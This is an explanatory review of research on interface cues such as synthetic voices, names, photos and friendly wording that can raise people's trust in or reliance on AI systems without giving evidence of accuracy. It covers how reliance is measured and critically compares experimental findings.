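# Interface cues that raise trust in an AI system without giving evidence of its accuracy

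## How a cue can change reliance without changing the case for it

A trust cue is a feature of an AI system's presentation that can make people trust the system more, or follow it more often, even though it is as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. A human voice, a first name, a confident tone, a doctor's title, a famous logo or a slider that lets the user nudge the result can all work this way. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study these cues because most people who use an AI system cannot check most of its output. A patient who asks a chatbot about two medicines, or a buyer who gets an automated assessment of a used car's price, has to decide how much to rely on the answer. They base this partly on what they know of the system's record and partly on how it looks and sounds.

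The problem predates chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed decades of work on autopilots, plant controllers and navigation systems, and it opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Following a system when it is wrong is now called overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called underreliance.

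### Trust, reliance and warrant

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, so a driver who takes the turn the navigation system recommends is relying on it, even if they would say they don't trust it.

Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes in the middle of this sequence, so later factors can still affect reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues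 (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

Warrant is the evidence that makes following a system reasonable, chiefly evidence that the system is accurate on the task at hand. A user can trust a system and rely on it without warrant. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is the closest of these to warrant, and the other two can support inferences about performance. Lee and See also hold that trust forms through feeling and analogy as well as analysis,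 so a pleasant voice could raise trust without giving any information about performance, process or purpose.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a causal test for the same idea. Trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would, at least in principle, change the trust. If engineers replaced the model with a worse one but kept the same voice, trust based on the system's record would fall as mistakes accumulated, but trust based on the voice would not. Someone who trusts an excellent system because of its voice has about the right amount of trust, but would trust a bad system with that voice just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for trust like this, which is appropriate but not warranted.

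Calibration is how closely a user's confidence matches the system's actual rate of correct answers, and discrimination is how well the user can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and will still accept every error. Lee and See draw a related distinction between the calibration of trust and its "temporal specificity", meaning how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's performance.

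### When a cue is empty

A cue carries no evidence about an answer when

P(cue | answer right) = P(cue | answer wrong).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right after the user sees a cue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the cue's probability on right answers to its probability on wrong ones. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. For example, a system that is right three times out of four starts at odds of 3 to 1. If a reassuring phrase appears on 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the odds after reading the phrase are still 3 to 1. A feature present on every answer, such as a synthetic voice, also leaves the odds unchanged, because both probabilities are 1. A phrase that appeared on 60% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones would triple the odds to 9 to 1. This is why calibrated wording, which sounds more confident when the answer is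 more likely to be right, counts as evidence.

The result of the test depends on which set of answers it covers. Suppose people use two systems equally often. One is right 90% of the time and carries a famous logo; the other is right 60% of the time and has no logo. Out of 200 answers, 100 from each system, 150 are right and 50 are wrong. The logo appears on 90 of the 150 right answers (60%) and 10 of the 50 wrong ones (20%), so across all 200 it is good evidence that an answer is right. Seeing it should raise a user's odds that the answer is right from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. Among the better system's answers alone, however, the logo appears on all 90 right ones and all 10 wrong ones. The user can infer from the logo which system they are using, but not which one in ten of its answers is wrong.

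Evidence about a system's average accuracy is still useful. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that disclosing an AI adviser's accuracy made participants less likely to switch to the judgments of low- and medium-quality advisers, but did not change how often they switched to those of high-quality ones. Disclosure therefore brought reliance closer to what each adviser's accuracy justified. Whether users can also judge individual answers depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on robots, point out that if errors are random, nobody can spot them, so the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate. If errors have a pattern, such as a system mispricing convertibles, users can hope to judge case by case, and information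 about the individual answer becomes valuable.

Few experiments include a cue constructed to carry no information about whether the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) does, and the cue is agreement between two of the model's own verdicts. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that had looked at both the photographs and the technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate verdicts the model gave from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose 64 listings so that the separate verdicts agreed on 32 and disagreed on 32, and in each half the overall advice was right on 24 and wrong on 8. (The resulting 75% accuracy comes from this selection and doesn't measure the model's ability.) Agreement therefore accompanied half of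 the right advice (24 of 48 listings) and half of the wrong advice (8 of 16).

Participants had no way of knowing this because they received no feedback on their answers. In ordinary life, two sources that agree are better evidence than one if they are independent, but here both verdicts came from the same model and could be wrong for the same reason. Whether a cue is informative therefore depends on the setting, and a sensible person may respond to an uninformative cue because it resembles an informative one.

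### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It requires only one decision per question, but it counts users as relying on the AI even when they would have made the same decision without it. If a doctor and a diagnostic program both diagnose pneumonia, their agreement is weak evidence that the program influenced the doctor.

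Many experimenters measure reliance by asking for an answer, showing the AI's advice, and asking again. They then count how often users switch when their first answer differed from the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the user switches to the AI's answer, and underreliance as the share of disagreements with a right AI in which the user does not. Schemmer and colleagues use two similar measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both approaches leave out questions on which the user and AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses, nobody can infer reliance from them.

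Studies differ in what they count as overreliance. If a user and an AI independently make the same mistake and the user keeps that answer, an older convention counts it as overreliance, while the convention of Schemmer and colleagues excludes it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the older convention, ten used Schemmer's, and two used a third. Twenty of the 22 asked users for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure alone shows whether the reliance was appropriate. A user with a switching rate of 60% could be catching most of the AI's errors or hardly any.

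Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real decisions have no such step because the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and that people may cling to a guess once they have committed to it. Where no first answers exist, researchers can estimate acceptance from a control group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for some of its data. For each case, it takes the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI and calculates the proportion by which that share was lower among people who saw the advice. The method counts any movement away from the advice as zero, so it cannot detect when advice makes people less likely to agree with the AI.

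For numerical judgments the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 240 has moved 40 of the 100 units towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. This ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator is then nearly zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, excludes cases where the advice and the first guess were less than five units apart and forces the remaining ratios to lie between 0 and 1. Calculated this way, the weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A statistical model fitted to the same kind of round put the personal AI's weight at 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. Comparing weights across experiments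 is therefore risky unless both teams calculated them in the same way. Like raw switching, the weight does not measure whether the move brought the estimate closer to the truth.

All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that users don't accept a long exchange at a single moment, and that a reply can have correct facts but faulty logic, so a user may adopt one part and discard another. They suggest tracking how much of the system's text remains in the user's final version, or planting errors and recording who checks. Most of the evidence on trust cues still comes from more structured tasks.

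### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

Many studies of interface cues report only a questionnaire score for trust, which may be a poor guide to behaviour. Participants typically rate the whole system once, but they decide whether to rely on it answer by answer. Time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect how people act, independently of trust, and Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

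An experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) shows how much different measures of a cue's effect can differ. The 407 participants decided whether to approve a risk budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts' assessment, and decided again. For some, the assistant was warm and used emojis; for some, it tied its explanations to their job or hobbies. Each cue on its own reduced the drop in participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, so the assistant was less persuasive on this measure. Neither cue detectably changed scores on the trust questionnaires or participants' decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

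Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more. On a trust scale alone, they would have appeared more cautious. The null result on decisions is less firm than it looks, because a shift of a few points in confidence may not be enough to change a yes-or-no choice. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether following the assistant did any harm.

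### What an empty cue does to accuracy

Suppose a user answers 100 questions alone and then reconsiders each after seeing the AI's answer. The user and the AI agree on 60 questions, so the user has no other answer to switch to. Of the 40 questions on which they disagree, the AI is right on 24, the user is right on 10, and both are wrong on 6.

Now add a cue that makes the user 25 percentage points more likely to switch, and suppose it has the same effect in all three groups, as one would expect of a cue that carries no information about which group a question belongs to. Among the 24 it produces 6 extra switches on average, each of which turns a wrong decision into a right one. Among the 10 it produces 2.5 extra switches, each of which ruins a right decision. Among the 6 the user trades one error for another. The net effect is 6 − 2.5, or 3.5 more correct decisions. In general,

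change in correct decisions = disagreements × rise in switching × (share where the AI is right − share where the user is right),

which here is 40 × 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 3.5.

Swapping the 24 and the 10 makes the user the better judge, and the same voice or logo then reduces the number of correct decisions by 3.5. Whether the cue helps or hurts depends entirely on who tends to be right when the user and the AI disagree.

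The formula can be put more simply in terms of total scores. On the 60 questions where user and AI give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so those questions don't affect the difference between their scores. The gap of 14 among the disagreements is therefore also the gap between their totals. If both are right on 54 of the 60, for instance, the user alone scores 64 and the AI alone scores 78. A user who never switches gets 64, one who always switches gets 78, and one who switches at the same rate in every kind of disagreement scores somewhere in between. An empty cue changes how often the user switches, which moves their score within this range. It cannot raise the score above 78, because beating the AI requires switching more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

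Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in which people see the recommendation from the start. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong and the AI does better than chance, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow and never exceeds the AI's. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice at random, the person's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. This result requires only that the AI beat chance, not that it beat the user, because the person in this model overrides advice at random, whereas the user in the example above falls back on their own answer, which is often correct.

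The results of the used-car experiment largely fit this reasoning. On listings where the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%. It also cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, so they followed wrong advice 12.5 points more often. Because the advice was right on three listings in four, correct decisions rose by about 3.8 points (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5). On listings where the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Judged by accuracy alone, the display of agreement was a success, but Mishra and colleagues observe that the same rise in adherence could lower accuracy if the people were more reliable than the AI.

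A positive total also hides the decisions that the cue made worse. In the worked example, the net gain of 3.5 correct decisions consists of six that the user corrected minus 2.5 that the user had right and then abandoned. Where some errors are more serious than others, the losses can outweigh the gain. Six corrected restaurant choices, for example, do not make up for 2.5 missed tumours. Still, the arithmetic is a reason not to be suspicious of every trust cue. Some users show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm known to err even when it errs less than they do. For them, a cue that gives no evidence of accuracy can move reliance toward the level that the evidence supports. If an AI is far more accurate than its users, the case against such a cue has to rest on something other than average accuracy.

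### Information that separates right answers from wrong ones

The formula assumes that the cue raises switching equally in all disagreements. If it doesn't, the gain is the number of disagreements where the AI is right times the rise in switching in those cases, minus the number where the user is right times the rise in switching in those cases. If information raised switching only where the AI was right, the second product would be zero.

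| What raises switching by 25 points | AI right in 24, user right in 10 | AI right in 10, user right in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| A cue that acts on all disagreements alike | +3.5 correct decisions | −3.5 |
| Information that acts only where the AI is right | +6 | +2.5 |

Unlike an empty cue, information about when to follow the AI helps even if the AI is less accurate overall than the person using it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two reasons people do worse than a rational decision-maker. They may follow the AI at the wrong overall rate, or they may fail to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't. An empty cue can shrink or enlarge the loss from the first problem, but it can't reduce the loss from the second.

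In practice, much is lost when people confuse correct AI suggestions with incorrect ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. In one assisted condition, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Perfect discrimination would give 100% and 0%. Participants had some sense of when to resist, since they adopted wrong suggestions less often by 16 percentage points, but they still adopted most of the wrong ones.

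*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) varied how much of an AI assistant's work was shown to raters who were checking factual claims. When raters saw only the evidence the assistant had gathered and the search results, without its overall judgment, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims it had judged correctly. On claims it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. No other presentation raised accuracy on the first group of claims without lowering it on the second. The comparison covers only claims on which the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower, so it doesn't show whether evidence would protect people equally well from mistakes made with high confidence.

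## A humanlike voice

AI systems can now speak their answers, and some synthetic voices include breaths and hesitations. A voice that reads out right and wrong answers in the same way gives no evidence of accuracy, but it may still affect how much people trust an answer, because voices carry many of the signals people use to judge one another.

### What listeners hear in a voice

Listeners judge how sure a speaker is partly from pitch, loudness and timing. The first experiment in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* varied these features at random and compared the versions that participants picked as more certain with those they rejected. In a separate session a week apart, participants picked the versions that sounded more honest. The patterns of pitch, loudness and timing behind the two judgments were strikingly similar, so a voice that sounds sure is also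 likely to sound honest, even though a speaker can be certain without being honest, and vice versa.

A lower pitch does not always signal more confidence. *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels* compared vowels in a Chinese dialect with earlier results on English sentences. In both, unconfident speech had the highest average pitch, neutral speech had the lowest, and confident speech fell in between. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference*, cite work in which pitch, speaking speed and the placement of fillers such as "um" all affected how confident a speaker seemed.

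People seem to carry these habits over to machines. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI* (2025), the information-systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt explains this by stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to new things as we do to similar things we already know. Listeners who know that a voice is synthetic may still react to it as they would to a person, and may overestimate the system's ability. Schmitt draws on a review of earlier research, not a new experiment. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker*, a systematic review, places the idea in the "Computers as Social Actors" research tradition and reports that listeners tend to prefer more natural voices in artificial agents.

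Treating pauses as a sign of uncertainty has some basis between people, since someone who pauses may be struggling to remember. But even there, vocal cues can mislead. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which listeners trusted some features of speech that were poor guides to whether the speaker was telling the truth. In synthetic speech, the pauses come from the software and its settings. Unless a designer connects those settings to the model's chance of being right, fluent delivery is not evidence that an answer is accurate.

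A voice may also raise trust by being pleasant or easy to follow. In *The Human Takes It All*, listeners rated humanlike synthetic voices as less eerie and more likable than mechanical ones. However, there is little evidence from studies of voice alone on whether liking a voice leads people to trust its answers. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of trust in agents that can seem unsettlingly close to human, and only two of those studies used agents that people could hear but not see or read.

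Experiments on voice test several easily confused changes. Some add speech to written answers, some replace a mechanical voice with a more human one, and some make a voice sound authoritative. A voice with audible breaths and an "um" sounds human but perhaps unsure, while a slow, flat, low-pitched voice may sound both mechanical and authoritative. A result on one change is therefore weak evidence about the others.

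### Speech added to written answers

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, randomly assigned 2,165 American adults to one of four versions of a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered either in text alone or in text that a synthetic female voice also read aloud, and it began each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. After each answer, they rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. The researchers wrote the answers in advance, so the results don't depend on how often language models of the time made errors.

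Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more humanlike, though by less than one point on a scale that goes up to 25. The voice did not detectably change how trustworthy they found the system overall, how much risk they saw in its answers or whether they meant to check them. The intention to check is the closest of these measures to reliance, and the null result on it is fairly precise. The voice could have lowered the odds of a stronger intention to check by about 20% at most, calculated from the published coefficient and its standard error.

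On average, the choice between "I" and "the system" did not affect any of the ratings. "I" raised trust only for medication, where participants who read or heard it rated the answers as more accurate and less risky. For careers, the effect was reversed. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert in the first case and a personal opinion in the second. They also note that participants may have stopped noticing an opening phrase that came with all 20 answers, whereas the voice continued throughout each answer. Because the effects were small, appeared in only two of five topics and went in opposite directions, they are weak evidence for any theory about pronouns.

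A later analysis of part of the same data gives a clearer idea of the size of the voice effect. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) selected 1,485 of the participants to balance four generations, from Generation Z to the Baby Boomers. The voice again raised accuracy ratings (odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22). This ratio compares speech with the average of the two conditions. Under the usual form of that coding, the ratio for speech compared directly with text is about 1.25, which would raise a 50% chance of a rating above a given level to about 56%. The pronoun had no detectable effect in this sample. The result is not an independent replication, because the participants all came from the earlier sample.

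The voice did not detectably affect one generation's accuracy ratings more than another's, but the generations differed in their general level of trust. Generation Z found the system less humanlike, less trustworthy and less accurate. Baby Boomers found it more humanlike than average but rated its answers less accurate. If seeing human traits in a system led directly to believing it, Baby Boomers' accuracy ratings should have been higher too.

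As far as the researchers knew, all the answers in the experiment were accurate, so the voice moved participants closer to the truth by raising their accuracy ratings. The concern is that it would also raise the ratings of false answers, which the experiment did not test. Cohn and colleagues recommend that designers use a voice only when the model's confidence in its accuracy is high, or add audible signs of uncertainty. Either measure would make the voice evidence about an answer's accuracy if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

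### Options in competing voices

In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) measured choices rather than attitudes such as ratings of accuracy. They compared Joey, an older Amazon voice that joins together fragments of recorded speech, with two neural-network voices that sound more lifelike. In a first test, 50 listeners found both neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals than Joey. Another 101 people heard descriptions of four pairs of meals and picked the more appealing meal in each pair. For 73 of them, Joey described one meal in a pair and a neural voice described the other. The remaining 28 heard only Joey.

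Participants who heard both kinds of voice more often chose the meals presented in the neural voice. Dubiel and colleagues call the effect small to medium (a Cramér's V of 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The test uses 146 observations from 73 people, apparently because it counts each person's choices for and against the neural voice as separate observations. Each person's two numbers determine each other, so the reported p-value of 0.033 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

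It is also unclear which quality of the voices produced the effect. Joey spoke at 100 words a minute and the neural voices at 150 and 180, and the slower speech may have made the meals harder to take in and remember. Joey also had the lowest pitch and the least variation in pitch, so a deep voice alone did not persuade people. Dubiel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which listeners found a standard synthetic voice more trustworthy than a neural one. When participants rated seven possible influences on their choices, the presentation of the meals received the lowest average rating, though it was not reliably lower than three of the others.

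Zhang and colleagues found far larger effects using questions that, unlike a choice between two meals, had a correct answer. Their 36 participants, young Chinese adults (average age 22.6), did shopping and question-answering tasks on a website that played synthetic female voices in Mandarin. In one question-answering task, participants selected information from several statements, and the researchers wanted them to select a false one. Participants chose the false statement 22.7% of the time with a neutral voice, 77.3% with an authoritative voice, and 76.4% with an exaggerated version of the authoritative voice.

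In the shopping task, the authoritative voice raised the choice of the targeted product from 2.9% to 35.3%, and the exaggerated version raised it to 61.7%. (The increase of 2,027.6% in the paper's introduction is this last figure measured against the tiny starting rate.)

The authoritative voice was designed to be slow and low-pitched, with few pauses. Measurements of the finished audio suggest that these features did not cause the voice's effect on participants. The table gives the acoustics of each voice at normal intensity and how often participants chose the false statement.

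| Voice | Average pitch | Speech onsets per second | Time in pauses | False statement chosen: neutral voice, then special voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 Hz | 4.6 | 35.8% | – |
| Authoritative | 238 Hz | 4.0 | 32.4% | 22.7%, 77.3% |
| Emotional | 323 Hz | 4.0 | 31.9% | 27.2%, 81.8% |
| Friendly | 225 Hz | 3.9 | 34.9% | 34.8%, 55.9% |

The emotional voice was much higher in pitch than the neutral one and the authoritative voice was slightly lower, yet both led listeners to choose the false statement about 55 percentage points more often. The friendly voice had the lowest pitch and the smallest effect. The emotional and authoritative voices were both slower than the neutral voice and paused less, which might have contributed to their effect. Any distinctive delivery might also draw attention to a statement when a plainer voice reads the alternatives.

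Because the target statement was false, the experiment was designed so that any extra choices of it counted as overreliance. It had no matching task in which the authoritative voice read a true statement that had to be chosen over false ones, where the voice might have helped.

### The same advice in two voices

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the voice, and found none. Their 81 participants each judged eight cases. For each case, they read a short description of a patient's symptoms in German, picked the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI symptom checker, and answered again. The recommendation agreed with their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, and a humanlike voice delivered two of each kind. The spoken explanation for each diagnosis was the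 same in both voices.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted it and in 1.2% when the recommendation agreed. The voice had no detectable effect on either figure, on the change in participants' confidence, or on the time they took to decide. Agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by 0.09.

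Participants noticed the difference between the voices, rating the humanlike one as warmer, more natural, more pleasant and more trustworthy. As with the warm assistant in the flood-barrier experiment described earlier, the humanlike voice changed participants' attitudes but not their decisions. But the two voices did not differ in how competent they seemed, and participants rated both as fairly artificial.

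The researchers recruited most participants through their own networks, 85% of the sample was under 35, and the analysis plan was not registered in advance. The researchers had no medical training and did not assess whether the diagnoses were correct, so a participant's change of mind is evidence of reliance but not of overreliance.

### Why the experiments disagree

Chance alone does not explain the gap between a rise of 55 points and the German experiment's finding of no detectable difference. In the German experiment, each voice delivered 162 contradicting recommendations. If these trials are treated as independent, the difference in switching has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The published model implies that a typical participant on a typical case switched about 45% of the time with the humanlike voice and 42% with the machine-like one. The true effect of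 the humanlike voice could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 15, and a rise of 55 is very unlikely.

The Mandarin estimate is much less precise. Its percentages match 5 and then 17 choices out of 22, which would give the rise a 95% interval of about 25 to 72 points. Even the low end of that interval is outside the range consistent with the German data. Small samples probably still inflated the result, because Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of voice, intensity and task, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually larger than the true difference.

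Both experiments counted choices, so the conflict isn't the familiar one between questionnaires and behaviour. The choices did differ in kind, because the German participants had already committed to a diagnosis, which can make people stubborn. But they gave it up in nearly half of the trials in which the AI contradicted it, which left plenty of room for a voice to raise or lower the rate.

Differences in how the voices sounded are a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues wanted to convey authority, whereas Röthlingshöfer and colleagues wanted to convey humanity, and some of the latter's choices may have offset each other. They gave the humanlike voice breaths and an occasional "ähm", which listeners can take as a sign of doubt. They also lowered the pitch of the machine-like voice and slowed it by 5%, and both changes match how the Mandarin voice was made to sound authoritative.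 This would fit with the equal ratings for competence. It is not a full explanation, though, because the emotional voice in the Mandarin experiment was as effective as the authoritative one, even though it was not designed to sound expert.

The difference between the tasks explains more. In the German experiment, participants heard one recommendation at a time, and the same voice spoke throughout a block of four cases. The voice could change how persuasive the whole system was, but it could not make one diagnosis stand out from the others on the screen. In the Mandarin choice task, the special voice seems to have read only the targeted statement, with the neutral voice reading its competitors. The meal experiment had a similar contrast between Joey and the neural voices, and it too found an effect on choices.

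Other results from the Mandarin participants support this reading. In another task, they rated their trust in false claims on a seven-point scale, with no competing statement to choose. The emotional voice, which had raised choices by 55 points, raised trust only from 4.97 to 5.20. A friendly voice lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant doubted the information because the friendly voice seemed too casual for the subject. When participants judged the credibility of reviews, the emotional voice lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47. These tasks used different topics and did not include the authoritative voice, so the comparison is only suggestive. An experiment could test this reading directly by giving the same authoritative voice to one option for some participants and to every option for others.

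If the effects depend on contrast between voices, large ones should occur where a designer can give one option a better voice than the others, such as a sponsored product in a spoken list. For an ordinary assistant, which reads everything in the same voice, the evidence suggests small effects or none.

Cohn and colleagues found that adding speech raised accuracy ratings by the equivalent of about 6 points on a 50% rate. The German experiment could easily have missed a change of that size in switching. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 5-point difference, it would have needed about 1,550 contradicting trials for each voice, nearly ten times as many as it had.

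In the earlier worked example, a voice that made the user 10 percentage points more likely to switch would add 1.4 correct decisions per 100 questions, or remove 1.4 if the user were more accurate than the system.

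## Names, faces and warm wording

A humanlike voice often comes with other human features, such as a first name, a photograph and friendly wording. Designers add these to make a system approachable, and critics worry that they make people trust it too much. Both groups assume that these features raise trust, but the evidence is mixed. An early experiment seemed to confirm the assumption, though it changed several features at once. Later experiments that separated the features have found weaker effects, and sometimes none.

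### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some had that same car with a female name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. Participants rated the car after a course of about six minutes. On another course, a vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be almost unavoidable.

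Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the unnamed self-driving car on a composite of ten trust measures. This effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Eight of the ten measures were questionnaire items, and on those alone the two self-driving cars did not differ reliably (p = 0.14, implied d of about 0.3). The cars differed clearly on the other two measures, which Waytz and colleagues call behavioural (d = 0.68). These were how much participants' heart rates rose after the collision and how startled participants looked to people who watched the videos.

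Heart rate and startle don't measure reliance directly, since a calmer passenger may trust the car more or may just find the voice soothing. It is doubtful that they measured trust in the car at all, because participants in the unnamed self-driving car reported far more trust than those in the ordinary car (d = 0.98), yet the two groups did not differ detectably on either reaction. Time spent looking away from the road would have been a better measure of reliance, since someone who relies on a car to drive need not watch the road. However, participants in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time, which was too little for a useful comparison.

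It is also unclear which feature made the difference. Participants heard the same script in a human voice in both cars, but the experimenter read it aloud in the unnamed car, so the words seemed to come from the car only when Iris spoke them. Waytz and colleagues argue that a car that seems to have a mind also seems more competent. But they measured "mind" by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. This is close to asking how well the car drives, so we would expect the answers to correlate with trust.

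Participants blamed Iris less for the collision than they blamed the unnamed car (d = 0.44). Since the other driver was at fault, the humanlike features moved people toward the right judgment. But the experiment included no accident that the car caused, so it did not test whether people would also excuse a humanlike car's own mistakes. Carmakers at the time worried more that people would rely on the cars too little. Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that the research had a grant from General Motors and that manufacturers wanted to know whether people would trust such cars enough to use them.

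*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* is a meta-analysis that pools 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. It tests the idea that people respond better to more humanlike robots but are repelled by those that look almost human. All the evaluations come from the Godspeed scales, questionnaires for rating robots, so they are evidence about attitudes and not about how people act on a robot's advice.

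### Name, photo and writing style

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, cite meta-analytic evidence that human features reliably raise trust in robots. In their own experiment, 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, and it recommended a particular investment. The researchers independently varied three features of the adviser: its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156"), its image (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer) and its writing style (friendly with small talk, or detached and procedural). The friendly style also came with non-verbal cues, such as dots on the screen while the adviser was "thinking". Each participant saw one of the eight resulting versions.

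Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how humanlike the adviser seemed. The table shows the effect of changing each feature, averaged over the other two.

| Change to the adviser | Rise in humanness rating | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly style instead of procedural | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Photo of a person instead of a computer | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.050 |
| "David" instead of a code | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.934 |

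The name had no effect, much as the choice between "I" and "the system" made no average difference in the chatbot experiment described earlier. An adviser called David, with a human face but a procedural style, scored 0.08 points lower than one that was machine-like in every respect, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The adviser with all three human features scored 0.57 points higher than the one with none (d = 0.35). The eight versions together explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, so how humanlike the adviser seemed depended far more on who was rating it than on its design.

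None of the features, alone or in combination, detectably changed cognitive trust (belief in the adviser's competence and reliability) or affective trust (a sense of its warmth and goodwill). Given the large sample and the published p-values, no single feature is likely to have shifted either kind of trust by more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

Yet participants who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more. Humanness ratings correlated with cognitive trust at 0.39 and with affective trust at 0.59. Reani and colleagues take this as a sign that human features raise trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem human. But they randomly assigned only the features, not how human the adviser seemed to participants. Someone who likes the adviser, or who tends to give high ratings, will score it highly on both scales, whatever it looks like.

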